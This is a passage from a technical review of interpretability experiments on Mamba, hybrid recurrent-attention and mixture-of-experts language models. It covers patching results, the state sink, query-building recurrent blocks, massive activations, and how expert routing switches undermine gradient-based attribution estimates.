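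Further patching showed that layer 39's convolution shifts each name to the next position before the recurrence stores it. Researchers found the same off-by-one pattern for induction, and it fits the convolution's role in Arora and colleagues' small models.

They next tried to change the model's answer by editing what layer 39 stores. For each name in each position, they averaged the recurrence's input at the token after the name. Subtracting the average for "John" and adding the one for "Mary" made the model favour the substituted name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable but much less compatible with those from the fourth and fifth positions, where names appear for the second time.

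Given this incompatibility, an earlier layer must have changed how the model represents a repeated name, because the convolution in this model reaches back only two tokens, which is too short to distinguish the third name from the fifth. In GPT-2, duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not trace how Mamba does it.

They also adapted edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to the connections between layers. They scored each connection separately at each token position instead of summing the estimates over all tokens, as the usual version does. To make the estimates more accurate, they averaged gradients over several partly patched runs. They then kept the smallest set of top-scoring connections that gave 85% accuracy. In that circuit, removing all of layer 39's outputs except those at the final token lowered accuracy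 only from 85.2% to 83.8%, so the layer contributes mainly at the final token, where the model predicts the answer.

The 85% was a target, so it does not measure the method's faithfulness. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also pruned a circuit without positions further, and it reached 88% accuracy on new prompts and kept 84% of the logit difference on a normalised scale. The 84% is close to the 87% for GPT-2's circuit, though the two scales are not identical. But the Mamba circuit is much harder to understand. In the version with positions, nearly every layer up to layer 40 receives names directly from the input. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe their result as a partial reverse-engineering, and they best explain how layer 39 reads out the names.

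That step occurs at a similar depth in other tasks. Layer 39 is about four-fifths of the way through its model. The key layer for induction in Mamba-130M was 17 of 24, and for factual recall in Mamba-2.8B, the recurrence carried subject information forward in layers 43 to 48 of 64. Mamba may therefore tend to retrieve stored information in a narrow band of layers after the middle of the network, although the evidence comes from only three tasks.

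### Amplifying a bottleneck

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for a bottleneck without choosing a task first. They split the weights of Mamba-130M into components and measured how each layer's computation was distributed among them. By their measure, ablating layer 20 changed the output about 800 times as much as ablating layer 19 or 21. In layer 20, they selected the 668 of 768 directions whose activity varied most with Δ, a step size that controls how strongly each token overwrites the state.

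Their intervention multiplies 435 of these directions by 5 and another 155 by 2. They chose the factors using general text, without tuning them to each benchmark. Across seven recurrent models and six benchmarks, average performance rose by 8.27%. In Mamba-130M, for example, success at finding a sentence hidden in a long text rose from 84% to 92%.

It is less clear that these gains come from relieving a bottleneck. The intervention amplifies most of the layer (590 of 768 directions). On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, the model scored 72.5% with no steering, 72.5% with the chosen directions and 67% with random ones. Choosing the right directions avoided harm but didn't improve accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that IFEval showed the largest gain, of 17.5%.

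Mohan and colleagues also trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, which did better on long texts. It combines seven changes that they did not test separately, so the improvement cannot confirm that layer 20 was the problem.

### The state sink

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) gives the strongest reason for caution about such localisations. Jiang and Zhang studied the state sink, Mamba's analogue of the attention sink, the tendency of transformer heads to attend to the first token. In Mamba, the step size Δ acts as a gate. When Δ is large, a layer forgets more of its old state and writes the current token strongly. In some units, Δ responds far more than usual to boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that opens a text.

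Jiang and Zhang tested whether the units that respond most are the ones the model relies on. In Mamba-1 a unit is a channel, and in Mamba-2 it is a head, whose channels share one Δ. They measured how much more each unit's gate responded to each of four classes of token than to other tokens, and applied a fixed threshold. A "specialist" passes the threshold only for the opening marker, and a "dual" unit passes it for two classes. In the largest Mamba-2, 5% of heads were specialists and 35% were dual, compared with 29% and 30% of channels in the largest Mamba-1.

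The experiment crossed four models with six interventions, seven sets of units, six ranges of layers, four tasks and three random seeds, for 12,096 combinations. Jiang and Zhang preregistered this design and their main predictions. They deferred two of the tasks and evaluated the remaining 6,048 combinations. The main outcome was the rise in prediction loss, measured in nats. A rise of one nat means the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

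In the 130M Mamba-1 model, silencing the specialist channels raised the loss on a text's first eight tokens by 3.76 nats more than silencing random channels did. The difference was 2.13 nats in the 2.8B model. For the specialist heads in Mamba-2, it was 1.12 nats at 1.3B and 1.84 nats at 2.7B. Probing the gate therefore identifies important units in both designs.

In Mamba-2, however, the signal the probe reads contributes little to the effect. The table shows how much the loss on the first eight tokens rose when Jiang and Zhang changed the specialists' Δ or silenced their output.

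| Model | Δ zeroed | Δ set to its median | Output silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M | 3.02 | 0.30 | 3.97 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 1.71 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.73 |

With newline predictions included, changing Δ in Mamba-2 never raised the loss by more than 0.16 nats, while silencing the output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The contrast with Mamba-1 is weaker than the first column suggests, because zeroing Δ removes the step size entirely in Mamba-1 but leaves a learned constant in Mamba-2. Setting Δ to its median instead also has only a small effect on these tokens in Mamba-1.

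### A second set of heads

Jiang and Zhang then chose a second set of Mamba-2 heads, those with the highest activation. At 2.7B, each set had 254 heads, and only 13 heads were in both. The next table shows the rise in loss from silencing each set, minus the rise from silencing random heads. A negative number means silencing the set raised the loss less than silencing random heads did.

| Model and target | Specialists | Most active | Shared heads | Specialists without shared | Most active without shared |
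|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, first tokens | 0.81 | 3.22 | 1.02 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | 1.21 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, first tokens | 1.70 | 2.40 | 1.26 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 3.40 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

The almost disjoint second set had at least as large an effect in every row, so the specialists are not the only heads that matter. Jiang and Zhang conclude that a probe finds a circuit, but not the only one. The last two columns weaken that conclusion, because both sets still have an effect without their shared heads only for newlines at 2.7B. At 1.3B, the specialists without the shared heads do less damage than random heads, which suggests that the first probe missed most of the important heads. For first tokens at 2.7B, the 13 shared heads account for much of the second set's effect.

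Two disjoint sets of heads with large effects may still belong to one circuit. If either set could do the job alone, silencing one would do little damage, because the other would take over. We would expect large damage from silencing either set if both were parts of a single larger mechanism. The experiment does show that a probe can find important heads and still miss others that matter as much.

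Similar gate responses were no better a guide to function. The gates of dual heads responded almost alike to opening markers and newlines, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical in direction. But random heads matched for size and depth reached 0.82 to 0.86. At 2.7B parameters, compared with silencing random heads, silencing the specialists raised the loss on newlines in Wikipedia text by 7.42 nats more, while silencing the dual heads raised it by 5.79 nats less. On a more varied text collection, silencing either group raised the loss more than silencing random heads did, by 1.57 nats for the specialists and 0.53 for the dual heads, so the size of the contrast depends heavily on the text.

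The specialists mattered for retrieval as well as boundaries. In a retrieval test with 1,024 tokens of context, Mamba-1 2.8B and Mamba-2 2.7B each succeeded in 30 of 30 trials. Silencing the specialists reduced this to 0 of 30, while silencing one random set of the same size left it at 30. When Jiang and Zhang silenced non-specialist units with high gate activity, Mamba-2 still succeeded in every trial, but Mamba-1 failed in every trial. On this task, the probe therefore identified the important units better in Mamba-2 than in Mamba-1, the reverse of the paper's main contrast.

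### Whether the problem is peculiar to state-space models

As a control, Jiang and Zhang classified and silenced attention heads in four Pythia transformers. In all four, silencing heads that attended strongly to the opening token had an effect 0.59 to 2.22 nats larger than silencing random heads on Wikipedia text. Only 2% to 12% of heads were dual, and silencing those had an effect of at most 0.16 nats. Overlap between head types therefore seems to be less common in Pythia than in Mamba-2.

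Jiang and Zhang attribute the difference to Mamba-2's shared gates. When many channels share one Δ, a boundary class may no longer have units of its own, and its processing could be spread over overlapping sets of heads. They tested a simpler explanation, that heads are coarser units than channels, by grouping Mamba-1's channels at random. Even with groups of 64, about 29% of the groups were specialists, compared with 5% of Mamba-2's heads. Coarseness alone does not explain the difference, but the two models also differ in state size and training data.

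The Pythia controls don't establish whether the set of specialist heads is unique, because Jiang and Zhang report the test with a second set of heads only for Mamba-2. In Pythia's middle and late layers, between 15% and 97% of heads counted as specialists, so some layers would have hardly any heads left to form a separate set of equal size. Mamba-1 also showed signs of the same problem. Besides the retrieval result, four other measures of the state sink agreed poorly with the probe in every Mamba model, with overlaps of 0.07 to 0.15, whereas Jiang and Zhang had predicted more than 0.4.

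A single experiment can also fail to identify the whole mechanism in dense transformers. GPT-2's backup name-movers take over when the regular ones are removed, and in Xu's comparison, the heads with the most suitable attention patterns were often not the ones that mattered. The general problem is therefore unlikely to be unique to state-space models, though shared gates may make it worse. Jiang and Zhang recommend choosing a second set of units by a different rule and silencing the parts that the two sets do not share, which takes only two extra ablations. They added this test and the comparison of Δ with output after registering their design, so both results need replication, ideally with the same test on Pythia and Mamba-1.

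## Interventions in hybrids of attention and recurrence

Pure recurrent models such as Mamba are convenient for experiments, but many recent open models are hybrids. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, built on a kind of linear attention. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, the model uses full attention in every fourth layer and in layer 93, and linear attention in the rest. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model with attention in a quarter of its layers did better than a pure transformer on mathematics, code and question answering.

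Some attention circuits found in transformers could also exist in hybrids, because the attention layers in both have the same parts. But a hybrid's attention layers get most of their input from recurrent layers, which may perform part of the computation that these circuits perform in a transformer.

### Gather and aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied how models retrieve information from their context. One of their tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where the model must output the letter of the right option. A "gather" head collects the content of each option at the last token of its line. In a later layer, an "aggregate" head attends from the end of the prompt to those tokens and picks out the right option. Bick and colleagues found this mechanism in a transformer and two Mamba models, whereas Arora and colleagues'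 small Mamba models completed recall in one layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the small models' size and artificial task.

A model's performance can depend on very few heads. Bick and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two of those layers. Removing either head lowered MMLU accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the level of random guessing. The full model was more robust. Removing the same aggregate head lowered its accuracy at looking up one of 20 dictionary entries from 86% to 62%. In the Mamba models, these heads spread their weight over more tokens, and more heads were needed to perform the same function.

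Bick and colleagues tested Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. When they stopped nine attention heads from bringing information to the final token, MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on tasks that mainly require stored knowledge stayed near 70%. They conclude that attention handles aggregation in hybrids. In another experiment that supports this, they trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate Llama's layers one by one, and the assembled model scored 33% on MMLU. Restoring Llama's own layer 17 raised the score to 50%, while restoring most other layers made little difference or lowered it.

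Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled attention in three hybrids, which could then no longer find a sentence hidden in a long text. They concluded that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. That doesn't follow, because a recurrent layer could be essential for preparing a look-up that it cannot perform by itself.

### Recurrent layers that build the query

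*Who Asks, Who Answers* describes this kind of contribution in Qwen3.5, whose recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet, and in IBM's Granite 4.0, whose recurrent layers use Mamba-2. Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight entries, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asks for the value of one key. The prompt also includes the start of the answer, so the correct next token is the value. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers in eight groups, each with three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer.

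The researchers first cut the model off after successive layers. Its answers were no better than guesses until they included attention layer 19 (counting from 0), when accuracy jumped to two-thirds of the full model's, after correcting for chance. They call this layer the reader, because it looks up the entry. They then intervened on the recurrent blocks in two ways:

- **Removal** ablates a block by setting its recurrent output to zero at every token, while leaving its feed-forward layers in place.
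- **Transplant** is activation patching of a block's output at the final token, between two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. If the model then answers the first prompt's question, the block's output determines which entry the model retrieves.

Removing the first block lowered accuracy to 0.01, but transplanting its output never changed the answer. The researchers call it the Encode block because it preserves each token's identity. Its role in this task is simple enough that replacing it with a single linear map, applied to each token separately, left accuracy at 1.00, although the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

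By contrast, transplanting the output of the block just before the reader, layers 16 to 18, redirected the answer in 97% to 99% of cases across three prompt formats. No other block had any effect. The researchers call this the Address block. To find out what this block supplies, they recomputed the reader's attention with either the query or the dictionary keys taken from a run without the block. The reader still attended most to the right entry on every prompt with the altered keys, but on only about half of the prompts with the altered query, so the block mainly shapes the query.

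The information comes from the block's recurrent state. Copying the state from just before the final token redirected 99% of answers, while copying the block's input at the final token redirected none. By the end of the prompt, the recurrent layers have therefore stored which key the question asks about, and they use it to build the query for the reader.

### Why removal alone misleads

Removing the Address block cut the reader's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06 and halved the model's preference for the right value over an alternative. Accuracy on the main prompt format stayed at 1.00, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the block's role in retrieval. Two later attention layers compensated, like GPT-2's backup name-movers, using a weaker signal about the question from later recurrent blocks.

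Removing the Encode block is also misleading. Its role in retrieval is generic enough that a linear map can replace it, but the collapse in accuracy when the block is removed might suggest that it chooses the entry.

The effect of an intervention also depends on how many layers are transplanted together. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting any one of the Address block's three layers alone changed no answers, so a layer-by-layer search would have missed the circuit. But in the one-billion-parameter Granite, transplanting a single layer redirected 93% of answers.

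### Qwen's block inside Granite

The researchers then replaced Granite's Address block with Qwen's. Because the two models represent information differently, the researchers ran both on the same inputs and fitted linear maps between their activations using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. These maps connected the inserted block to the rest of Granite, and the block then processed Granite's own sequence of tokens. The researchers did not change either model's weights.

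The table compares the resulting accuracy with three controls. The first leaves the gap empty, the second fills it with a linear map applied to each token, and the third inserts the new block with its recurrent output set to zero.

| Block from → inserted into | Empty | Linear map | No recurrence | Full block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite 4.0 1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0 1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
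| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite 4.0 7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0 7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The larger Granite has two readers, each with its own Address block, and Qwen's block replaced both. The reverse replacement worked poorly. The researchers scored that test right after Qwen3.5-9B's first reader, where the intact model reaches 0.75, so that later readers could not compensate.

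The controls rule out the linear maps and Qwen's feed-forward layers as simpler explanations, so Granite must be using something that Gated DeltaNet computes across tokens. This is good evidence for the weak version of universality, since models from different developers, with different recurrent layers, divide the task in the same way.

The result is weaker evidence that the two blocks work alike inside. The block only has to indicate which of eight keys the question names, and the researchers drew all the keys from a pool of 22 words. A linear map could translate that information however the block computed it. Inserting a few layers from a dense transformer would be a useful further control. If those layers worked equally well, the models would share the information needed by the component that reads it, but not necessarily a recurrent mechanism for producing it.

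### How the circuit spreads out in larger models

The next table gives results for six Qwen3.5 models, averaged over the three prompt formats. "Removed" is the accuracy without the Address blocks, and "redirected" is the share of answers that changed when the researchers transplanted all of a model's Address blocks at once.

| Model | Address blocks | Removed | Redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
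| 2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B (MoE) | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In models of up to 9B parameters, one block guides three readers because the first reader influences the later ones. In the two largest models, the first reader doesn't influence the later ones, and different blocks guide different readers, so no single block can redirect the answer. Repeating the successful 9B experiment on the 27B model would therefore show no effect, even though the two models belong to the same family and have the same ratio of recurrent to attention layers.

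The MoE model depends on its Address blocks far more than the dense 27B model does. But it also has fewer layers and only 3 billion active parameters, so its experts may not be the reason for the difference.

### Retrieval by the recurrent layers themselves

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found a similar division of labour with questions that require two steps. The model reads a story in which a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and is then asked where the ball is. It has to work out "Alice" before it can look up her location. Kale and colleagues copied the final token's residual stream from one story into another in which Alice was somewhere else. The model should then name her location in the second story if the copied vector carries "Alice", or her location in the first if the vector already carries the answer.

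In Nemotron-H, where only four of the 52 layers are attention layers, the vector carried "Alice" most strongly just before the last attention layer, and mostly carried the answer after it. Attention layers accounted for 95% of the change. To test what the recurrent layers contribute, Kale and colleagues replaced those layers' outputs with outputs from a prompt about Bob. This moved part of the look-up from Alice to Bob in all four hybrids they tested, including RecurrentGemma-9B, which Michalak and Abreu had also studied. Replacing the outputs of recurrent layers that had seemed unimportant also produced some look-ups of Bob, but left the look-up of Alice nearly intact.

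Recurrent layers can sometimes do the look-up as well. Kale and colleagues edited the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer so that it placed Alice in the kitchen. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 1.3 to 2.7. The model's first choice usually stayed the same, because attention had already given the original answer a large lead. One of the four, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, is a pruned version of a 12-billion-parameter model that showed no such effect. A finding about recurrent memory may therefore not transfer even between a model and its pruned version.

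Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion closer to Michalak and Abreu's in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They let Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B process a context, then kept either the recurrent state or the keys and values stored for attention before asking a question. Exact retrieval fell to zero with only the recurrent state, but kept 64% to 98% of its normal accuracy with only the keys and values. This is compatible with the Address block, because the recurrent layers still processed the question and could build a query from it.

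Erasing one memory puts a model in a state it never normally enters, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention memory from one real context with the recurrent state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and its own instruction about which language to answer in. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the value from the first context's dictionary in the language requested by the second context. An auditor who examined only the attention layers could therefore find the facts a hybrid retrieves but miss what determines how it responds.

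### How much known mechanisms explain

Researchers have identified three ways transformers retrieve an item from a list. If a prompt says which object is in which box and asks which box holds the hat, the model could use the hat's position in the list (positional retrieval), match the word "hat" (lexical), or follow a pointer to the answer itself (reflexive). Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, measured how often models use each one. They patched in activations from a second prompt designed so that each mechanism would lead to a different answer.

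Enouen and Galhotra made a preliminary check of three hybrids on 29 tasks. In RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite 4.0 1B, nearly half of the answers matched none of the three retrieval mechanisms. This could mean that recurrent layers retrieve information in some unknown way, but many answers are also unexplained in ordinary transformers. The three mechanisms account for between about 53% and 83% of answers in the 22 transformers tested, and for only 54% in Qwen3 1.7B, which is close in size to the two hybrids. In the third hybrid, Qwen3.5 4B, the balance between positional and other retrieval was within the normal range for transformers.

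RecurrentGemma and Granite differed more clearly from the other models tested in their use of reflexive retrieval. It made up less than 10% of their answers that fitted one of the three mechanisms, a smaller share than in any other model.

### Extreme activations before attention layers

Transformers have a few "massive activations", numbers in the residual stream that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They occur at particular tokens, often the first, and are closely tied to attention sinks. In a dense transformer they stay fairly steady through most of the middle layers. Su, Sun and colleagues found that in hybrids these activations peak just before each attention layer (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026).

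Activations between the peaks are higher when more of the layers use attention. In a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet hybrid with attention in one layer out of 12, they averaged 18% of the peak height. With attention in one layer out of three, they averaged 78%, much closer to the steady level in a transformer. The pattern also appeared in 12 released models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. When Su and colleagues trained small models with the attention layer at different depths, the peak moved with it, so the placement of attention is very likely the cause.

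In one case traced in detail, the layer before attention wrote a large value at one token, the attention layer used that token as a sink, and the same layer then added an opposite value that mostly cancelled the first. An SAE trained just before an attention layer may therefore have to fit outliers that are absent a few layers earlier. Because SAE training minimises squared error, these outliers could dominate what the SAE learns unless the researcher excludes or rescales them.

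The peaks also affect performance. Su and colleagues set the four largest coordinates of the first token to zero at the input of every attention layer in six hybrids. Average accuracy over ten tasks fell by 22% to 64% relative to its normal level. Retrieval accuracy fell most, by 88% on one test of finding hidden text, compared with 5% on a test of physical common sense. Zeroing four random coordinates instead had little effect in the two models where they tried it. Keeping activations high between peaks, as they are in a dense transformer, raised average accuracy on four retrieval tasks from 35.3% to 37.1% without retraining.

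## Interventions on routed experts

A patch in an MoE model can change which experts later layers use. The router's equations imply that gradients can fail to capture the effect of such a switch. How much this matters depends on how often real interventions cause switches and how much those switches change the answer.

### From a layer to a single expert

An MoE layer's output is a weighted sum of several experts' outputs, so a successful patch of the whole layer doesn't show which experts mattered. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tried to identify those experts in two models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each of its 48 layers, and Mixtral 8x7B uses 2 of 8 in each of its 32.

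The prompts were facts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the right answer and "Milan" as the wrong one. Lu and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowered the logit difference between the two answers. They then copied the output of one MoE layer at the last token from the clean run into the noisy run and measured

rescue = logit difference with the patch − logit difference without it

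Layer 44 in Qwen3 and layer 19 in Mixtral did best on the 128 facts used to choose a layer in each model. On a separate 128 facts used for testing, Mixtral's layer 21 did slightly better than layer 19.

In the second stage, they split the chosen layer's output into its experts' contributions:

contribution of expert e = layer output − layer output without e

patch for expert e = its contribution in the clean run − its contribution in the noisy run

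An expert that the router did not select contributes zero. The study considered only experts active for at least half of the first 128 facts, to avoid picking one that had done well on only a few, and chose the one with the highest average rescue. It then compared the chosen expert with others active in the same layer on the same prompt. The chosen expert's specificity is its rescue minus theirs.

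| Test facts | Qwen3, layer 44 | Mixtral, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue from the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Rescue from the selected expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Specificity of the selected expert | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 accounts for 51.4% of the layer's average rescue. A large router weight alone does not explain this, because expert 69's rescue was 0.459 higher than that of the active expert with the most similar weight. When Lu and colleagues scaled both experts' patches to the same length, the advantage fell to 0.188. A patch taken from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.032), so the expert's output carries information about the particular fact. The same procedure selected expert 69 in all 25 combinations of data split and activity threshold.

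The effect accounts for only a small part of factual recall. The noise had lowered the logit difference by about 5.7 on average, so patching the whole layer restored about a sixth of the loss and patching expert 69 restored about a twelfth. Patching the expert never made the right answer the model's top prediction. Among the most common types of fact, the amount it restored ranged from 1.39 for the place where a person worked to 0.02 for genres.

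In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active expert, partly because it was active for only 83 of the 128 test facts. Even on those facts, its specificity was negative (−0.08). Patching both experts chosen in the clean run gave a rescue of 0.461. This matches the whole layer's rescue, as expected, because the layer's output is the sum of its experts' contributions.

To test whether this pair was special, Lu and colleagues compared it with random pairs, which it beat by 0.303. That comparison is too easy, because most random pairs include an expert that was inactive in both runs, and patching such an expert has no effect. A fairer test used only experts that were active in at least one of the two runs, and the original pair still won by 0.176. This test covered the 70 facts for which the noise had changed the pair. Those facts make up more than half of the test set, so the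 pair evidently often changes between a clean and a corrupted run.

The effect was more concentrated in Qwen3 than in Mixtral, even though Qwen3 has eight active experts and Mixtral only two. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's many small experts may have narrower roles. But the two models also differ in their training and tokenizers, and the filters kept different facts for each.

### What fixed routing leaves out

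Lu and colleagues' method measures what an expert contributes given the router's choice in that run, not what would happen if the expert were unavailable. Suppose two experts push towards the right answer by 2 and 1 before weighting, and the router gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The layer then contributes 1.6, and with routing fixed, 1.2 of that comes from the first expert. If the router instead gave all the weight to the second expert, the layer would contribute 1, so losing the first expert would reduce the layer's contribution by only 0.6. If a third expert took the first one's place, the layer might contribute more than 1.6.

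The method also doesn't explain how the router selects the expert. If noise in the subject causes the router to drop an expert, the patch restores that expert's output but doesn't show why the router dropped it. The experiments also changed only the last token, so they don't trace how information about the subject reached that token.

Removing experts without replacing them can make each one look dispensable. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) set experts' outputs to zero at single tokens in six layers of OLMoE, removing up to seven of the eight active experts, starting with the highest-weighted. In the five tested layers between 0 and 9, removing seven raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats and removing seven by 0.431. However, they measured only the prediction made at the same token,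 so an early expert whose output matters for later tokens would also look unimportant.

Engmann and colleagues also tested whether an expert's importance can be predicted without an intervention. In OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they tried four statistics, including how often the router uses an expert and the expert's average weight when active. None reliably predicted whether removing one of a token's active experts would do more damage than removing another. The weight an expert received at that particular token predicted this only weakly, and only in OLMoE's last layer.

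### When later routers can respond

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured the effect of letting later routers respond to an intervention. They gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B 158 multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Both models select eight experts per token, from 256 in Qwen and 128 in Gemma. In one, two or three chosen layers, they replaced an active expert with an inactive one at the last token of the question. They then measured the change in the score gap between the reference answer and the highest-scoring alternative.

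They compared these measurements with predictions from gradients. Let f(t) be the score gap as the edited layers' outputs move gradually from the original experts' (t = 0) to the replacements' (t = 1). Then

first-order estimate = f′(0)

second-order estimate = f′(0) + ½ f″(0)

The first term is ordinary attribution patching. The second is a correction for curvature that Zhang and Wang proposed in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026). They also use the size of the second term relative to the first to flag unreliable estimates, but this check cannot detect a routing switch further along the path, because the switch doesn't affect either derivative at t = 0. Xu and colleagues' main baseline repeats the second-order estimate at five points along the path and recomputes the routing at each.

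Even this baseline did poorly. Its average error on the MMLU-Pro questions in Qwen was 0.063, compared with 0.068 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.122 for predicting no change. The additional derivatives helped somewhat more in Gemma, where they lowered the error from 0.148 to 0.114.

To find the cause, Xu and colleagues took 24 of the questions and tested 32 combinations of two or three replacements on each. They ran every combination twice in the real model, first letting later layers choose new experts and then making those layers keep their original experts, although the experts' weights could still change.

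| | Qwen3.6, free | Qwen3.6, fixed | Gemma 4, free | Gemma 4, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the true effect | 0.1078 | 0.0983 | 0.4007 | 0.3718 |
| Average error of the five-step estimate | 0.0553 | 0.000249 | 0.1215 | 0.001385 |
| Five largest effects it identified | 63.3% | 100% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

Holding the choice of later experts fixed cut the gradient method's error by a factor of about 220 in Qwen and 90 in Gemma, and lowered it on every question. The interventions kept 91.2% of their average effect in Qwen and 92.8% in Gemma, so the error did not fall merely because the effects were smaller. This is strong evidence that expert switches cause nearly all of the method's error on these interventions.

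The averages are similar, but individual effects differ considerably between the two runs. In Qwen, the effect of a given combination differed by 0.058 on average, more than half the size of a typical effect. In Gemma, it differed by 0.123, almost a third of the typical size. These differences are close to the gradient method's errors when routing was free, which suggests that the method roughly predicts what an intervention would do if the later experts stayed the same. At least one later layer changed its experts in 91.5% of Qwen's combinations and 83.5% of Gemma's.

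Using more points along the path did not help. On a subset of eight combinations per question, going from five points to 20 changed Qwen's error from 0.05692 to 0.05691 and Gemma's from 0.1152 to 0.1134. The reason is that the total change has two parts:

f(1) − f(0) = sum of the smooth changes + sum of the jumps

If the score gap rises steadily by 1 along the path but drops by 3 when an expert switches halfway, the true change is −2. The slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so the method predicts +1 however many points it uses.

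Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found a related problem with Integrated Gradients, which attributes a model's output to its input tokens. The method averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, and the tokens' scores should add up to the total change in the output. In OLMoE, the discrepancy was large when the model recomputed its routing along the path and much smaller when the routing stayed fixed. But with fixed routing, the scores measure only the tokens' influence through a given set of experts and omit their influence on which experts run.

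### Predicting the switches

Xu and colleagues' correction estimates the effect of the switches separately. They first run the original prompt and record every router's scores, along with the outputs that both selected and unselected experts would give. They then compute how a change in one expert's output would shift the scores of later routers and the final answer. For a given replacement, this lets them predict the scores at the next router, apply its selection rule, add the effect of any switch and continue to the next layer. They make this calculation with later experts free to change and again with them fixed, and use the difference:

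prediction = second-order estimate + (response with free experts − response with fixed experts)

No part of this formula is fitted to measured effects. Compared with the five-step baseline, the formula reduced the error by 60% to 63% on the three sets of questions in Qwen and by 22% to 47% in Gemma. It also identified more of the five largest effects among the 32 combinations, 79.2% versus 63.3% in Qwen and 83.3% versus 78.3% in Gemma, though the gain in Gemma is about as large as its standard error. In Qwen, adding up the measured effects of the individual replacements identified 69.2% of the five largest, so the effects of replacements in different layers do not just add up.

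The correction is currently too slow to be a useful shortcut. For one question in Qwen, setup took about 67 seconds, and computing the second-order estimates for all 32 combinations took another 44 seconds. Running the model on those combinations took 2.3 seconds and gave the exact answers. Testing more combinations per question would not help, because each second-order estimate takes longer than running the intervention itself.

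The gains were also much smaller in earlier tests with 16-bit numbers, a common format for running large models. At 16-bit precision, the correction reduced the error on MMLU-Pro by only about 6% in Qwen and 14% in Gemma, compared with 60% and 47% at 32-bit precision.

Ordinary attribution patching can still narrow the search for large effects. It found 54% of the five largest effects in Qwen and 63% in Gemma, compared with the 16% that a random choice would find. A researcher could use it to make a generous shortlist of interventions and then run them with free routing, though the shortlist would still miss some large effects.

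### Editing experts and steering the router

Permanent edits to an expert's weights can also change the routing, because they change the layer's output and therefore the input to later routers (*MoEEdit*, 2026). *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) compared the routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B before and after 1,000 factual edits. On facts that the edits were supposed to leave alone, the routing similarity score was 25 to 31 after ordinary fine-tuning and 87 to 90 after MoEEdit's method, which avoids changes along the directions that routers use. A successful edit is therefore even weaker evidence about where a fact is stored than it is in a dense model, since it may have worked by changing which experts later layers use.

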